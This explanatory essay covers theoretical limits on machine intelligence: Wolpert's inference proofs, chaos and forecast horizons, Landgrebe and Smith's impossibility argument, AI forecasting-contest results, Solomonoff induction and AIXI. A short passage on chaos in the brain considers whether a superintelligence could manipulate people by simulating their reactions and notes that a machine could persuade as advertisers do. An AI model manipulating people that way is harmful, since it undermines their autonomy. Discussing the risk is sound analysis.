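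Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature, and so knew the future as well as the past. Wolpert's proof shows that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, adds that a team of intellects would not help, even with an overseer who passed each question to the right member. The team and its overseer would together make up one device, so the proof would apply to them, as it would to a machine made of a million narrow programs.

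The proof holds under any laws of physics, because the contradiction arises whichever histories those laws allow. It does not depend on chaos, quantum uncertainty or the speed of light, and it applies even to a device that could solve the halting problem. Loading the right answer into the device beforehand does not help, because the device would still have to display it.

A second device may be able to answer the question that defeats the first. Call the devices Alice and Bob, and suppose that the setup of one never restricts the setup of the other. If each could infer the other's conclusion, Bob would have a setup that guarantees his answer matches Alice's, and Alice would have one that guarantees her answer is the opposite of his. Someone could use both setups at once, and the two answers would then have to be both the same and different. So at most one of them can infer the other. Wolpert's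 jokingly named "monotheism theorem" includes the more general result that, in any group of such independent devices, at most one can infer all the rest.

He also considers devices that are right only some of the time, and measures their accuracy on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. If Alice and Bob each choose between two setups by flipping a fair coin, the product of their accuracies about each other cannot exceed ¼. Both can be right 75% of the time, but if one is always right, the other can only guess.

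The theorems guarantee very few failures. Wolpert shows that every device must fail on at least one yes-or-no question, and on at least three if an independent device can infer its conclusion and the two devices' conclusions are not always the same or always opposite. The questions in his proofs are about a device's own answer, or the answer of another device that can predict it. A doctor looking for a cure does not need to ask either kind. Wolpert says the limits often do not matter, because people want answers to particular questions.

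He proves that for any single fact, some device can infer it. This is weaker than it sounds, because his definition counts a device as inferring a fact even when it is right by accident. The proof uses a device that answers "no" in setups that occur only when "no" is correct. The loose definition makes the impossibility result stronger, since no device can infer every fact even by that standard.

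### How far the limits are above the brain

A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. If each passes on up to ten signals a second, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, although other ways of counting give figures a thousand times higher or lower. On this estimate, a kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle compute about 10²⁵ times as fast as a brain.

Physics would also allow more computation on the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. At body temperature, Landauer's minimum would allow a machine with the same power to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, or seven million for each operation in the brain. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, while light is more than two million times faster.

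The data centre in the table already performs about a million times as many operations per second as the brain, using about 50 million times as much power. It isn't a million times better at answering questions, so a count of operations is a poor measure of intelligence. But the comparison does show that human brains are not close to the physical limit on computing speed. No physically possible machine could know everything or search without limit, but one could compute far faster and remember far more than any person. If machines cannot greatly outperform people, it must be for another reason, such as much of the world being too unpredictable for extra computing to help.

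## From 1963: forecasting chaotic and complex systems

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered by accident that a forecaster can know all the rules and still be unable to forecast very far ahead. In 1961, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he set out to repeat part of a simulation he had run on a small computer model of the weather. He typed in numbers from a printout that showed only three decimal places, so 0.506127 became 0.506. The model contained no randomness, yet by the second simulated month its weather looked nothing like that of the first run.

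In 1963 Lorenz published a simpler example, three equations for a layer of fluid with a heat source below it:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = 28x − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is the speed at which the fluid circulates, with its sign giving the direction, and y and z describe how the fluid's temperature varies from place to place. The fluid keeps reversing direction at irregular intervals. The exact starting values determine everything that follows, but two runs that start almost alike soon reverse at different times, behaviour that mathematicians call chaos.

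### How far ahead a forecast can reach

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially on average. An initial error δ becomes about δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent, after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, in each Lyapunov time, which is 1/λ. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of a, the forecast is useful until

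t = (1/λ) ln(a/δ).

Lorenz recalled that errors in his 1961 model doubled about every four days, which makes the Lyapunov time 5.8 days. The rounding changed one number by 0.000127. If an error of 1 is enough to ruin the forecast, the formula gives a horizon of 52 days, in line with what he saw. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would add 40 days in this model (ln 1,000, or about 6.9, Lyapunov times). A further 40 days would require another thousandfold improvement.

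Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, put the limit for forecasting the real atmosphere at about ten days. Beyond that, a simulation is less accurate than a guess based on the local historical climate. They note that short-range forecasts have improved at a steady rate, and suspect that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder.

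The formula may be too optimistic for weather, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. An error about a thunderstorm grows within hours, while one about a storm system a thousand kilometres wide takes days. Lorenz argued in 1969 that better instruments therefore bring shrinking gains. In one idealised theory of turbulence, each time observers halve the size of the smallest feature they can see, they extend the forecast by only about 63% as much as the previous halving did, so all the extensions together can never exceed 2.7 times the first. If the atmosphere works like this, no instruments could extend a detailed forecast beyond a certain length of time.

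### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses a ball bouncing without friction among three disks, each with a radius of R = 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the others.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. It strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A ball on a parallel path a tiny distance db to one side strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Reflection doubles this difference, so the paths then diverge at an angle of 2dθ. By the time the balls reach the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least (2L/R) db, or five times the original gap.

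After 12 bounces the gap has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has become 2.4 centimetres, which is enough to turn a direct hit into a miss. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

He treats the width of an atom as the smallest possible error because of the uncertainty principle, by which fixing an object's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. But the principle is much less restrictive for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the smallest possible error would be around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. The limit of 12 bounces is too low, but reducing the error ten-millionfold adds only ten more. With an error of a hundredth of a millimetre, the forecast would fail after four or five bounces.

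### Averages and steering

Often nobody needs a detailed forecast. In the long run, Lorenz's fluid spends half its time turning each way, even though no one can say which way it will be turning at a moment far in the future. Similarly, a forecaster can say how often it rains in Lisbon in March without knowing whether it will rain there on a particular day next year.

Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. They describe two harder cases, in which the averages drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

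An agent can also act on a system instead of only watching it. Suppose a camera locates the pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre, and a magnet nudges it back on course between bounces. The error grows to a little over half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the camera and magnet correct it again. The ball can stay in play indefinitely, although the controller never predicts more than one bounce ahead. Professional players do something similar. Heninger says they catch the ball on the flippers and repeatedly send it up the same ramp, avoiding the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic.

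A system that is sensitive to small changes can take less energy to steer. In 1985 a NASA spacecraft reached a comet after five passes by the Moon, on a route so sensitive that short engine burns were enough to redirect it.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also rule out much of what people achieve, since they too have to plan in an unpredictable world. To show that a machine could do little better than people, a critic would have to establish that people have already found nearly all the regularity there is. Continuing scientific progress suggests that they have not. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* proposes asking a machine for plans that do not depend on unpredictable events.

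Steering a chaotic system requires a way to push it soon enough, which nobody has for hurricanes. Being able to steer a system also doesn't make it possible to predict what the system would do if left alone. A machine could work out how to keep a pinball in play, even though no machine could work out where the ball would be after 30 bounces if nobody touched it. Chaos therefore rules out a machine that can answer any question, but not one that is far better than people at getting results.

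### Chaos in the brain

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, which also published Heninger's work, applies the same reasoning to people. It reports that chaotic activity in neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second. By the horizon formula, measuring the neurons a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by less than seven seconds. A superintelligence could not manipulate someone by simulating exactly how their brain would react to every possible sentence.

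However, AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic processes in people at every scale, from molecules to societies, so some behaviour is predictable long in advance. Advertisers persuade people without simulating anyone's neurons, and a machine could do the same.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that good rules of thumb are hard to find, and that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma. It expects extra intelligence to be less useful in chaotic settings, but not useless.

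### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025), they argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument and answers objections.

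They reason that computers can only run algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. The human mind and its surroundings are complex systems, which evolve, depend on context, exchange energy with their environment and have no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce the behaviour of a complex system such as a human being.

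The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. Rolling one fair die a million times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does rolling a million dice once.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the alternative with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 is 1.05. But a single player who keeps going will win about half the rounds, and one win and one loss together multiply the money by 0.9, so the player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,150, while the typical player has 52 pence. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few with enormous winnings pull up the average.

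They argue that machine learning depends on a similar regularity. A system learns from examples, and the usual mathematical guarantee that it will do well on new cases holds only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that each kind of case is as common as before. In a non-ergodic world the distribution changes, so success on past data doesn't guarantee success on future data.

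Some non-ergodic processes are easy to model, such as the gamble, which a few lines of arithmetic describe completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge this, but say that real complex systems lack the recurrent patterns that make such modeling possible.

A non-ergodic process can also be easy to learn. Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Across all the coins, the average rate of heads is 50%, but no single coin settles at that rate, so the process is non-ergodic. Someone who flips one coin twenty times will nearly always know which kind it is, and can then predict it well. Learning becomes difficult when the world's rules keep changing, but even then the loss of a guarantee does not prove that the learner will fail.

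### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

Many physicists would object that the brain is a physical system and that computers can simulate physical systems. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, and it is a physical version of the original Church–Turing thesis, which concerns calculation. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary Turing machine cannot reproduce quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. If the principle is true, a powerful enough quantum computer could simulate a brain, including everything that makes it intelligent.

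Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture and that current physics is too incomplete to support it. They add that a simulation needs the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the brain's surroundings, which nobody could ever obtain. Finally, they argue that an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events, which would not help anyone forecast an open environment.

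Landgrebe and Smith's second answer is correct about any attempt to copy a particular brain atom by atom, but it replaces their claim of mathematical impossibility with a much weaker one. They are materialists, and they do not say that a brain's workings would be uncomputable if someone knew them. A program that thinks like a person might then exist, and the obstacle would be that people cannot find it.

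The third answer is mistaken because being intelligent is not the same as predicting the future. Chaos might soon make a simulated brain behave differently from the original, but the simulation could still learn a language or prove a theorem. Heninger and Johnson raise a better objection: simplified models of neurons may be inadequate if chaos amplifies events inside each cell. A simulation might then need to include proteins or even atoms, which would take vastly more computation. They regard this as an open question.

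### Whether intelligence requires a model of the brain

Even if nobody ever has an adequate model of the brain, that would rule out a machine that matches the brain only if matching an ability required modelling the organ behind it. Pocket calculators multiply and chess programs beat world champions without modelling anyone's neurons. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that arithmetic and chess have fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a career. But then the obstacle would be the changing environment, which people face too.

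Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. If changing conditions made good responses impossible, people could not produce them either. Brains must therefore exploit patterns that survive the changes, or correct their mistakes quickly. A machine that kept learning after its training might do the same, and the argument about ergodicity does not show that it could not. The claim that people respond without preparation is also doubtful, because an adult has decades of experience and a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

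Evolution produced the brain without a model of it. Random mutations created variations, and those that helped animals reproduce became more common, even as the environment kept changing. Engineers train neural networks in a loosely similar way. An optimiser adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network scores well, so nobody has to write down equations for intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a trained network is itself a mathematical model, fitted to past data. Theorems show that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, but Landgrebe and Smith rightly point out that these theorems don't show that training will find the right function, or that a stable one exists to be found. Evolution does show that a search can produce general intelligence without anyone first understanding how intelligence works, though this doesn't guarantee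 that engineers will succeed, since evolution worked with living tissue and had far more time.

### How well AI forecasts real events

Landgrebe and Smith distrust high scores on existing benchmarks and predict that machines would fail tests that use constantly renewed, non-ergodic data withheld from training. Forecasting contests are close to such tests, because their questions concern politics, markets and other parts of a changing world, and training data cannot contain the outcome of an event that has not happened.

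The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular contest, the Metaculus Cup, that is open to people and machines. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, one of the site's basic bots came 37th of 551 in summer 2025. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot called laertes led the summer 2026 Cup on 20 August, with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company whose system came third in the spring 2026 Cup, but a year before this article he had written that language models could not compete with the best people. In November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cited the Cup as an example of AI forecasters equalling or beating the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

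A separate Metaculus series, FutureEval, compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the round that began in January 2026, in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their scores on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones could not influence the choice. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

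For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

A score of 0 is a tie. If the bots had forecast 50% and the professionals 61%, the bots would score about −20. The latest results are in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

| Round | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for professionals? |
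|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In about a year, the gap between the professionals and the bots shrank from 20 points to almost nothing. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time. This does not prove that they are equal. The spring results, for instance, were compatible with anything from a lead of nearly 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 for the bots. In the summer round, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

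Other evidence points the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that many of the institute's questions are too routine, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A database can provide much of the answer to such questions, whereas decision-makers often ask about new situations with little data. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but its objection is reasonable. The objection applies less to FutureEval, which includes many questions about politics and business, although some of those are routine too.

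These results count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction. Machines now do about as well as some of the best human forecasters on questions about a changing world, so changing conditions do not put machines at the special disadvantage that the argument requires. But forecasting is only one ability, and the contests leave out some important kinds of question. Alexander's example is how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Such forecasts are hard to score because only one election result happens.

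The contests also measure machines against people, so they cannot show how close either is to the best possible forecast. Bots will overtake the professionals only slightly if chaos and missing information make the best possible forecast just a little better than theirs, but should beat them by a wide margin if there is much more regularity to find. The change between the two rounds of 2026 is too small to favour either possibility.

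## From 1963: universal prediction and the ideal agent AIXI

In the 1950s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap was working on a logic of induction for measuring how strongly any evidence supports any prediction. If such a system were correct, a machine could apply it to all available evidence, and no other forecaster could do better. In 1963 Putnam published a proof that no such machine can exist. A year later Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that comes close to the ideal, although no computer can run it. Hutter later based the ideal agent AIXI on this predictor.

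### Putnam's diagonal argument

Suppose a predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and gives a probability for each symbol before it appears. Such sequences can represent almost any subject, since computers store all data as 0s and 1s. Putnam set two conditions for a perfect predictor. It should eventually detect any computable pattern, so that from some point on it always gives the right symbol a probability above 50%. It should also be computable, because otherwise nobody could use it.

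Putnam's proof is somewhat complicated. Sterkenburg (2018) gives a simpler version in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. This version takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence that defeats it.

1. Run the predictor before any symbols have appeared.
2. If it gives 1 a probability above 50%, write 0. Otherwise, write 1.
3. Run the predictor on the sequence so far, and choose the next symbol by the same rule.
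4. Repeat step 3 forever.

The predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 50%. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running the predictor and applying the rule. Every computable predictor therefore misses at least one computable pattern.

Laplace's rule estimates the probability that the next symbol is 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) ÷ (number of symbols so far + 2). A program can defeat this rule by always writing the symbol to which the rule gives the lower probability, and writing 1 when the two are tied. The first estimate is 1/2, so the program writes 1. The next three estimates are 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, so it writes 0, 1 and 0. The sequence continues to alternate, but the rule never detects the pattern because it ignores the order of the symbols. A programmer could add a check for alternating symbols, but another sequence would defeat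 the improved predictor. Guessing at random does not help much either. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, points out that a program can work out which symbol a random guesser is less likely to choose, and write that one.

Putnam concluded that there could be no "cleverest possible" learning machine. He thought science avoided the problem because scientists propose theories and can accept the first one that fits all the data, then move to the next if new data contradict it. If anyone ever proposes the true theory, they will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that this method depends on where the theories come from, and that a predictor based on probabilities does just as well if given the same theories. Neither method can detect every computable pattern if a program has to generate the theories. The same limit would apply to a human scientist if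 a computer could, in principle, reproduce her predictions.

Sequences that defeat a predictor are rare in nature, because something has to run the predictor and then do the opposite of what it predicts, which the weather does not do. An opponent in a game or a financial market might do this if they had a copy of the predictor.

### Solomonoff's predictor

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) based probabilities on the lengths of programs. If a coin toss decides each bit of a universal machine's input, the chance of producing a particular program of l bits is 2⁻ˡ, which is also the share of time that program would get in Levin's search. The probability of a sequence is the chance that the machine's output begins with it, which is the sum of 2⁻ˡ over all the programs that print it.

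To predict the next symbol, we discard every program that contradicts the data, then add up the weights of the remaining programs that print each possible symbol next. Suppose there were only four programs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: print 0 forever | 2 bits | 8/32 | 000000… |
| B: repeat 01 | 3 bits | 4/32 | 010101… |
| C: repeat 010 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 010010… |
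| D: print 0, then 1 forever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 011111… |

All four programs start with 0, so a first symbol of 0 rules none of them out. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is the combined weight of B, C and D divided by the total weight, which is 6/14, or 43%. If a 1 appears, A is ruled out. B and C now print 0 and D prints 1, so the probability of a 0 is 5/6, or 83%. If a 0 then appears, D is ruled out, and the probability of a 1 is 80%. If a 1 appears after that, only B remains, and the predictor gives the rest of B's output a probability of 100%.

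The real predictor includes every possible program. If a program of b bits produces the sequence, the predictor makes at most b mistakes, where a mistake means giving the actual next symbol a probability of 50% or less. That program always fits the data, so the total weight of the programs that fit never falls below 2⁻ᵇ. The total starts at no more than 1, and each mistake removes at least half of what remains, so there can be no more than b of them. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even over a billion symbols.

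A similar limit applies when the source is random, like a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the mid-1980s, Solomonoff squared the gap between the predictor's probability and the true one at every step. If a program of b bits describes the source, the expected sum of these squares is less than b ln √2, or about 0.35b, however long the sequence is. For a program of 1,000 bits, the sum is below 347. On average, then, the predictor's probability is off by ten percentage points or more fewer than 34,700 times in total.

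Solomonoff's predictor is also a universal predictor, which means that in the long run it does nearly as well as every computable predictor. Suppose a forecaster loses one point for giving the actual outcome a probability of 50%, two points for 25%, three for 12.5%, and so on. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves a general bound on how far a weighted mixture of predictors can fall behind any of its members. With Solomonoff's weights, the mixture loses at most b points more than a computable predictor whose program has b bits. This holds on every sequence, even one that no program could produce. But b could be many millions for a program that contains everything a weather service knows, so Solomonoff's predictor might take a very long time to do nearly as well.

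### Why no computer can run it

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it is not computable. To add up the weights, a computer would have to determine which programs will ever print the data, which is a form of the halting problem.

If a computer ran more and more programs for longer and longer, its total for any sequence would rise towards the correct value. But a prediction compares two such totals, so the estimate can go up and down as both rise. It eventually settles, but nobody can tell when it has. Mathematicians call such a quantity limit-computable. Solomonoff thought this was unavoidable, since someone who has searched for a pattern without success can never be sure that another ten minutes would not reveal one.

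Anyone who wants a forecast has to stop the calculation at some point. Sterkenburg notes that if a program decides when to stop, the procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If something other than a program decides, a machine could not follow the procedure.

The predictions also depend on the language the programs are written in. If B had 5 bits in the example and C had 3, the predictor would give a 1 after 010 a probability of 20% instead of 80%. Defenders correctly point out that any general-purpose language can run programs from any other using a translator of fixed length, so changing the language adds only a fixed number to the limit on mistakes. But that number can be arbitrarily large, and for a given amount of data, a suitable language can produce almost any prediction.

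Defenders also suggest using computable approximations, and argue that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Sterkenburg reports the philosopher Sven Neth's reply that these two answers do not work together, because two approximations based on different languages may never agree, however much data they have.

### Powerful predictors must be complicated

Solomonoff's formula fits on one line, but Legg proved that no equally simple program can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

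The proof uses Putnam's construction. Suppose a predictor's program is 500 bits long. A program that produces the sequence defeating it needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions, so it is perhaps 600 bits long. The predictor therefore cannot learn every sequence that a 600-bit program can produce. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must be roughly n bits long.

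Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than this is enough. It must be given the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. It runs all the programs side by side until that many have printed enough symbols, then copies one whose output matches the data. As the data grow, it eventually settles on a program that is right from then on. But no general method exists for finding that number.

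The sequences that require complicated predictors are extraordinarily slow to compute. A single short predictor can learn any sequence that some program produces fast enough, printing the nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps. After n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and follows the first one that matches the symbols so far. The theorem therefore does not imply that a general predictor of the physical world has to be complicated. Speed is the greater obstacle, because after 200 symbols the short predictor would need about 2⁴⁰² steps, more than Lloyd's limit for everything the observable universe has computed so far.

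Mathematicians also face a limit on what they can prove about powerful predictors. Beyond some level of complexity, which Legg puts at around 1,000 bits, a consistent formal system contains no proof that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. Otherwise, a short program could search for such a proof and print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, contradicting the result that powerful predictors are complicated. Legg concludes that research on very general predictors must eventually rely on experiments. Engineers already develop AI systems mostly by experiment, though for more practical reasons.

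### The ideal agent AIXI

In 2000 Hutter turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent, called AIXI, by adding a rule for choosing actions. At each step AIXI acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can be a chess opponent, a maze, or a person who asks questions and rewards correct answers. AIXI chooses each action as follows.

1. It considers every program that could be running the environment, and discards those that contradict what has happened so far.
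2. It gives each remaining program of l bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ.
3. For every possible plan, including how to respond to each thing that might happen, it works out the average total reward, using these weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, sees the result and starts again.

Suppose an agent has ten pulls to divide between two levers, and it knows that the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Two programs fit its experience so far. The first has the right lever always giving 0, and the second has it always giving 1. The first program is two bits shorter, so the agent gives it four times the weight, which makes its probability 80%.

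Pulling the left lever ten times would earn 5. If the agent tries the right lever first, it has a 20% chance of earning 10 and an 80% chance of earning 4.5, because it would switch to the left lever if the first pull earned nothing. The average is 5.6, so AIXI tries the right lever. With fewer than four pulls remaining, it would stay with the left one. AIXI needs no separate rule about when to explore, because its calculation already includes the value of what it learns.

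### A measure of universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) uses the same weights to give any agent a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, described by what it would do after any history, and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the average total reward the agent would earn in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.

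By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

This matches the ordinary idea that a general agent should cope with many situations, but the weights overwhelmingly favor simple environments. A game that takes at least 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of at most about 10⁻³⁰¹, so even perfect play adds almost nothing to the score. An agent could raise its score more by improving very slightly in one of the simplest environments. The score also doesn't test the unity claim, because a large collection of narrow programs could earn the same total as a single general capacity.

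### Priors that make AIXI behave badly

Solomonoff's predictor recovers from a bad choice of language because it eventually sees every symbol, including those it predicted wrongly. An agent may not recover, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how much harm a bad choice of language can therefore do to an agent.

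Suppose the lever example has a third program, in which pulling the right lever even once ends all rewards forever, and that in the chosen language this program is two bits shorter than the shorter of the other two. It then has a probability of 76%, and pulling the right lever has a lower expected reward than pulling the left one, however many pulls remain. All three programs predict the same rewards from the left lever, so pulling it never changes their probabilities. AIXI therefore pulls the left lever forever, even if the right one would have given twice the reward.

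Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior dogmatic. For any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions that a program could follow), they construct a prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the expected reward stays above some small level. Suppose AIXI earns a point for each symbol it predicts correctly, and the policy is to get only every third symbol right. If AIXI plans over a long enough period, it would follow this policy and predict fewer symbols correctly than someone guessing by coin toss.

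They also construct a prior that mixes up the effects of actions so thoroughly that every action has the same expected result, which makes an agent with a limited lifetime indifferent between them.

These results undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. AIXI's score can be close to the lowest any agent can get if it and the measure use different languages. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores almost as high as AIXI in some language. Hutter had also proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter found that this is true of every agent, because for any agent, some environments reward exactly what it does and punish everything else.

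The languages in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of what makes a programming language natural, and a small change to the language can produce a prior that makes AIXI follow a particular policy whenever it expects that policy to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. Such a change makes programs from the original language only about ten bits longer.

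One remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of the possible environments at random, according to their current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. In the lever example, this agent would sooner or later try the right lever, which would be disastrous if that lever really did end all rewards. Leike and Hutter note that an agent guaranteed to learn in every environment may have to do things it expects will greatly reduce its reward. No agent can be sure of both discovering every opportunity and avoiding every trap, since in some environments it can only tell them apart by trying them.

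AIXI is also further from being computable than Solomonoff's predictor. In another 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although a limit-computable agent can come within any chosen margin of its expected reward. In principle, an ordinary program could also come this close. Rewards in the distant future count for very little in their version of AIXI, so the program could store AIXI's choices for a long initial period in a table. But nobody knows how to work out what the table should contain.

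### Versions that a computer can run

Hutter proposed a computable version called AIXItl, which considers only agents whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t steps to choose an action. It first searches all proofs up to a certain length for programs that provably never overestimate the reward they will earn. At every step it runs all these programs and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate of its reward. By AIXI's standard of expected reward, it does at least as well as any of these programs.

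AIXItl first searches for proofs, which takes exponential time. It then needs about t × 2ˡ steps for each action, as many as Levin's search needs to find an l-bit program that runs for t steps. Like Levin's search, AIXItl is computable but infeasible.

In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues published a version of AIXI that ran on ordinary computers. Their program, MC-AIXI, replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. To choose an action, it simulated randomly sampled futures instead of evaluating every possible plan. It learned to play noughts and crosses and a three-card version of poker without being told the rules. In a simplified Pac-Man, it learned to find food and avoid ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts when a power pill made them vulnerable.

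*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the measure into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. The test generates random programs in a very simple language, uses each one as an environment for an agent, and averages the agent's rewards across them. Short programs come up more often, so they get more weight in the average, as the formula requires. An agent that acted at random scored about zero, standard learning methods did better, and MC-AIXI scored highest.

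These experiments show that a scaled-down AIXI can learn several small tasks with a single method. They provide little evidence about harder tasks, because the games were tiny and simple environments like these suit such an agent. Much of MC-AIXI's success also came from giving up most of AIXI's generality, since its small set of models is an inductive bias that happens to suit short games.

Some researchers think that modern neural networks approximate Solomonoff's predictor, though no one designed them to. Ebtekar and colleagues, for example, see preliminary evidence of this in today's leading AI systems. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and others, who set a network's internal numbers at random and recorded what it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones, with simplicity measured by a standard compression method. Sterkenburg finds this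 interesting but doubts that Solomonoff's theory helps explain it. For any computable predictor, one can choose a language that makes it count as an approximation of Solomonoff's, so calling a network an approximation doesn't explain why it works until someone justifies the choice of language.

### The objection to Occam's razor

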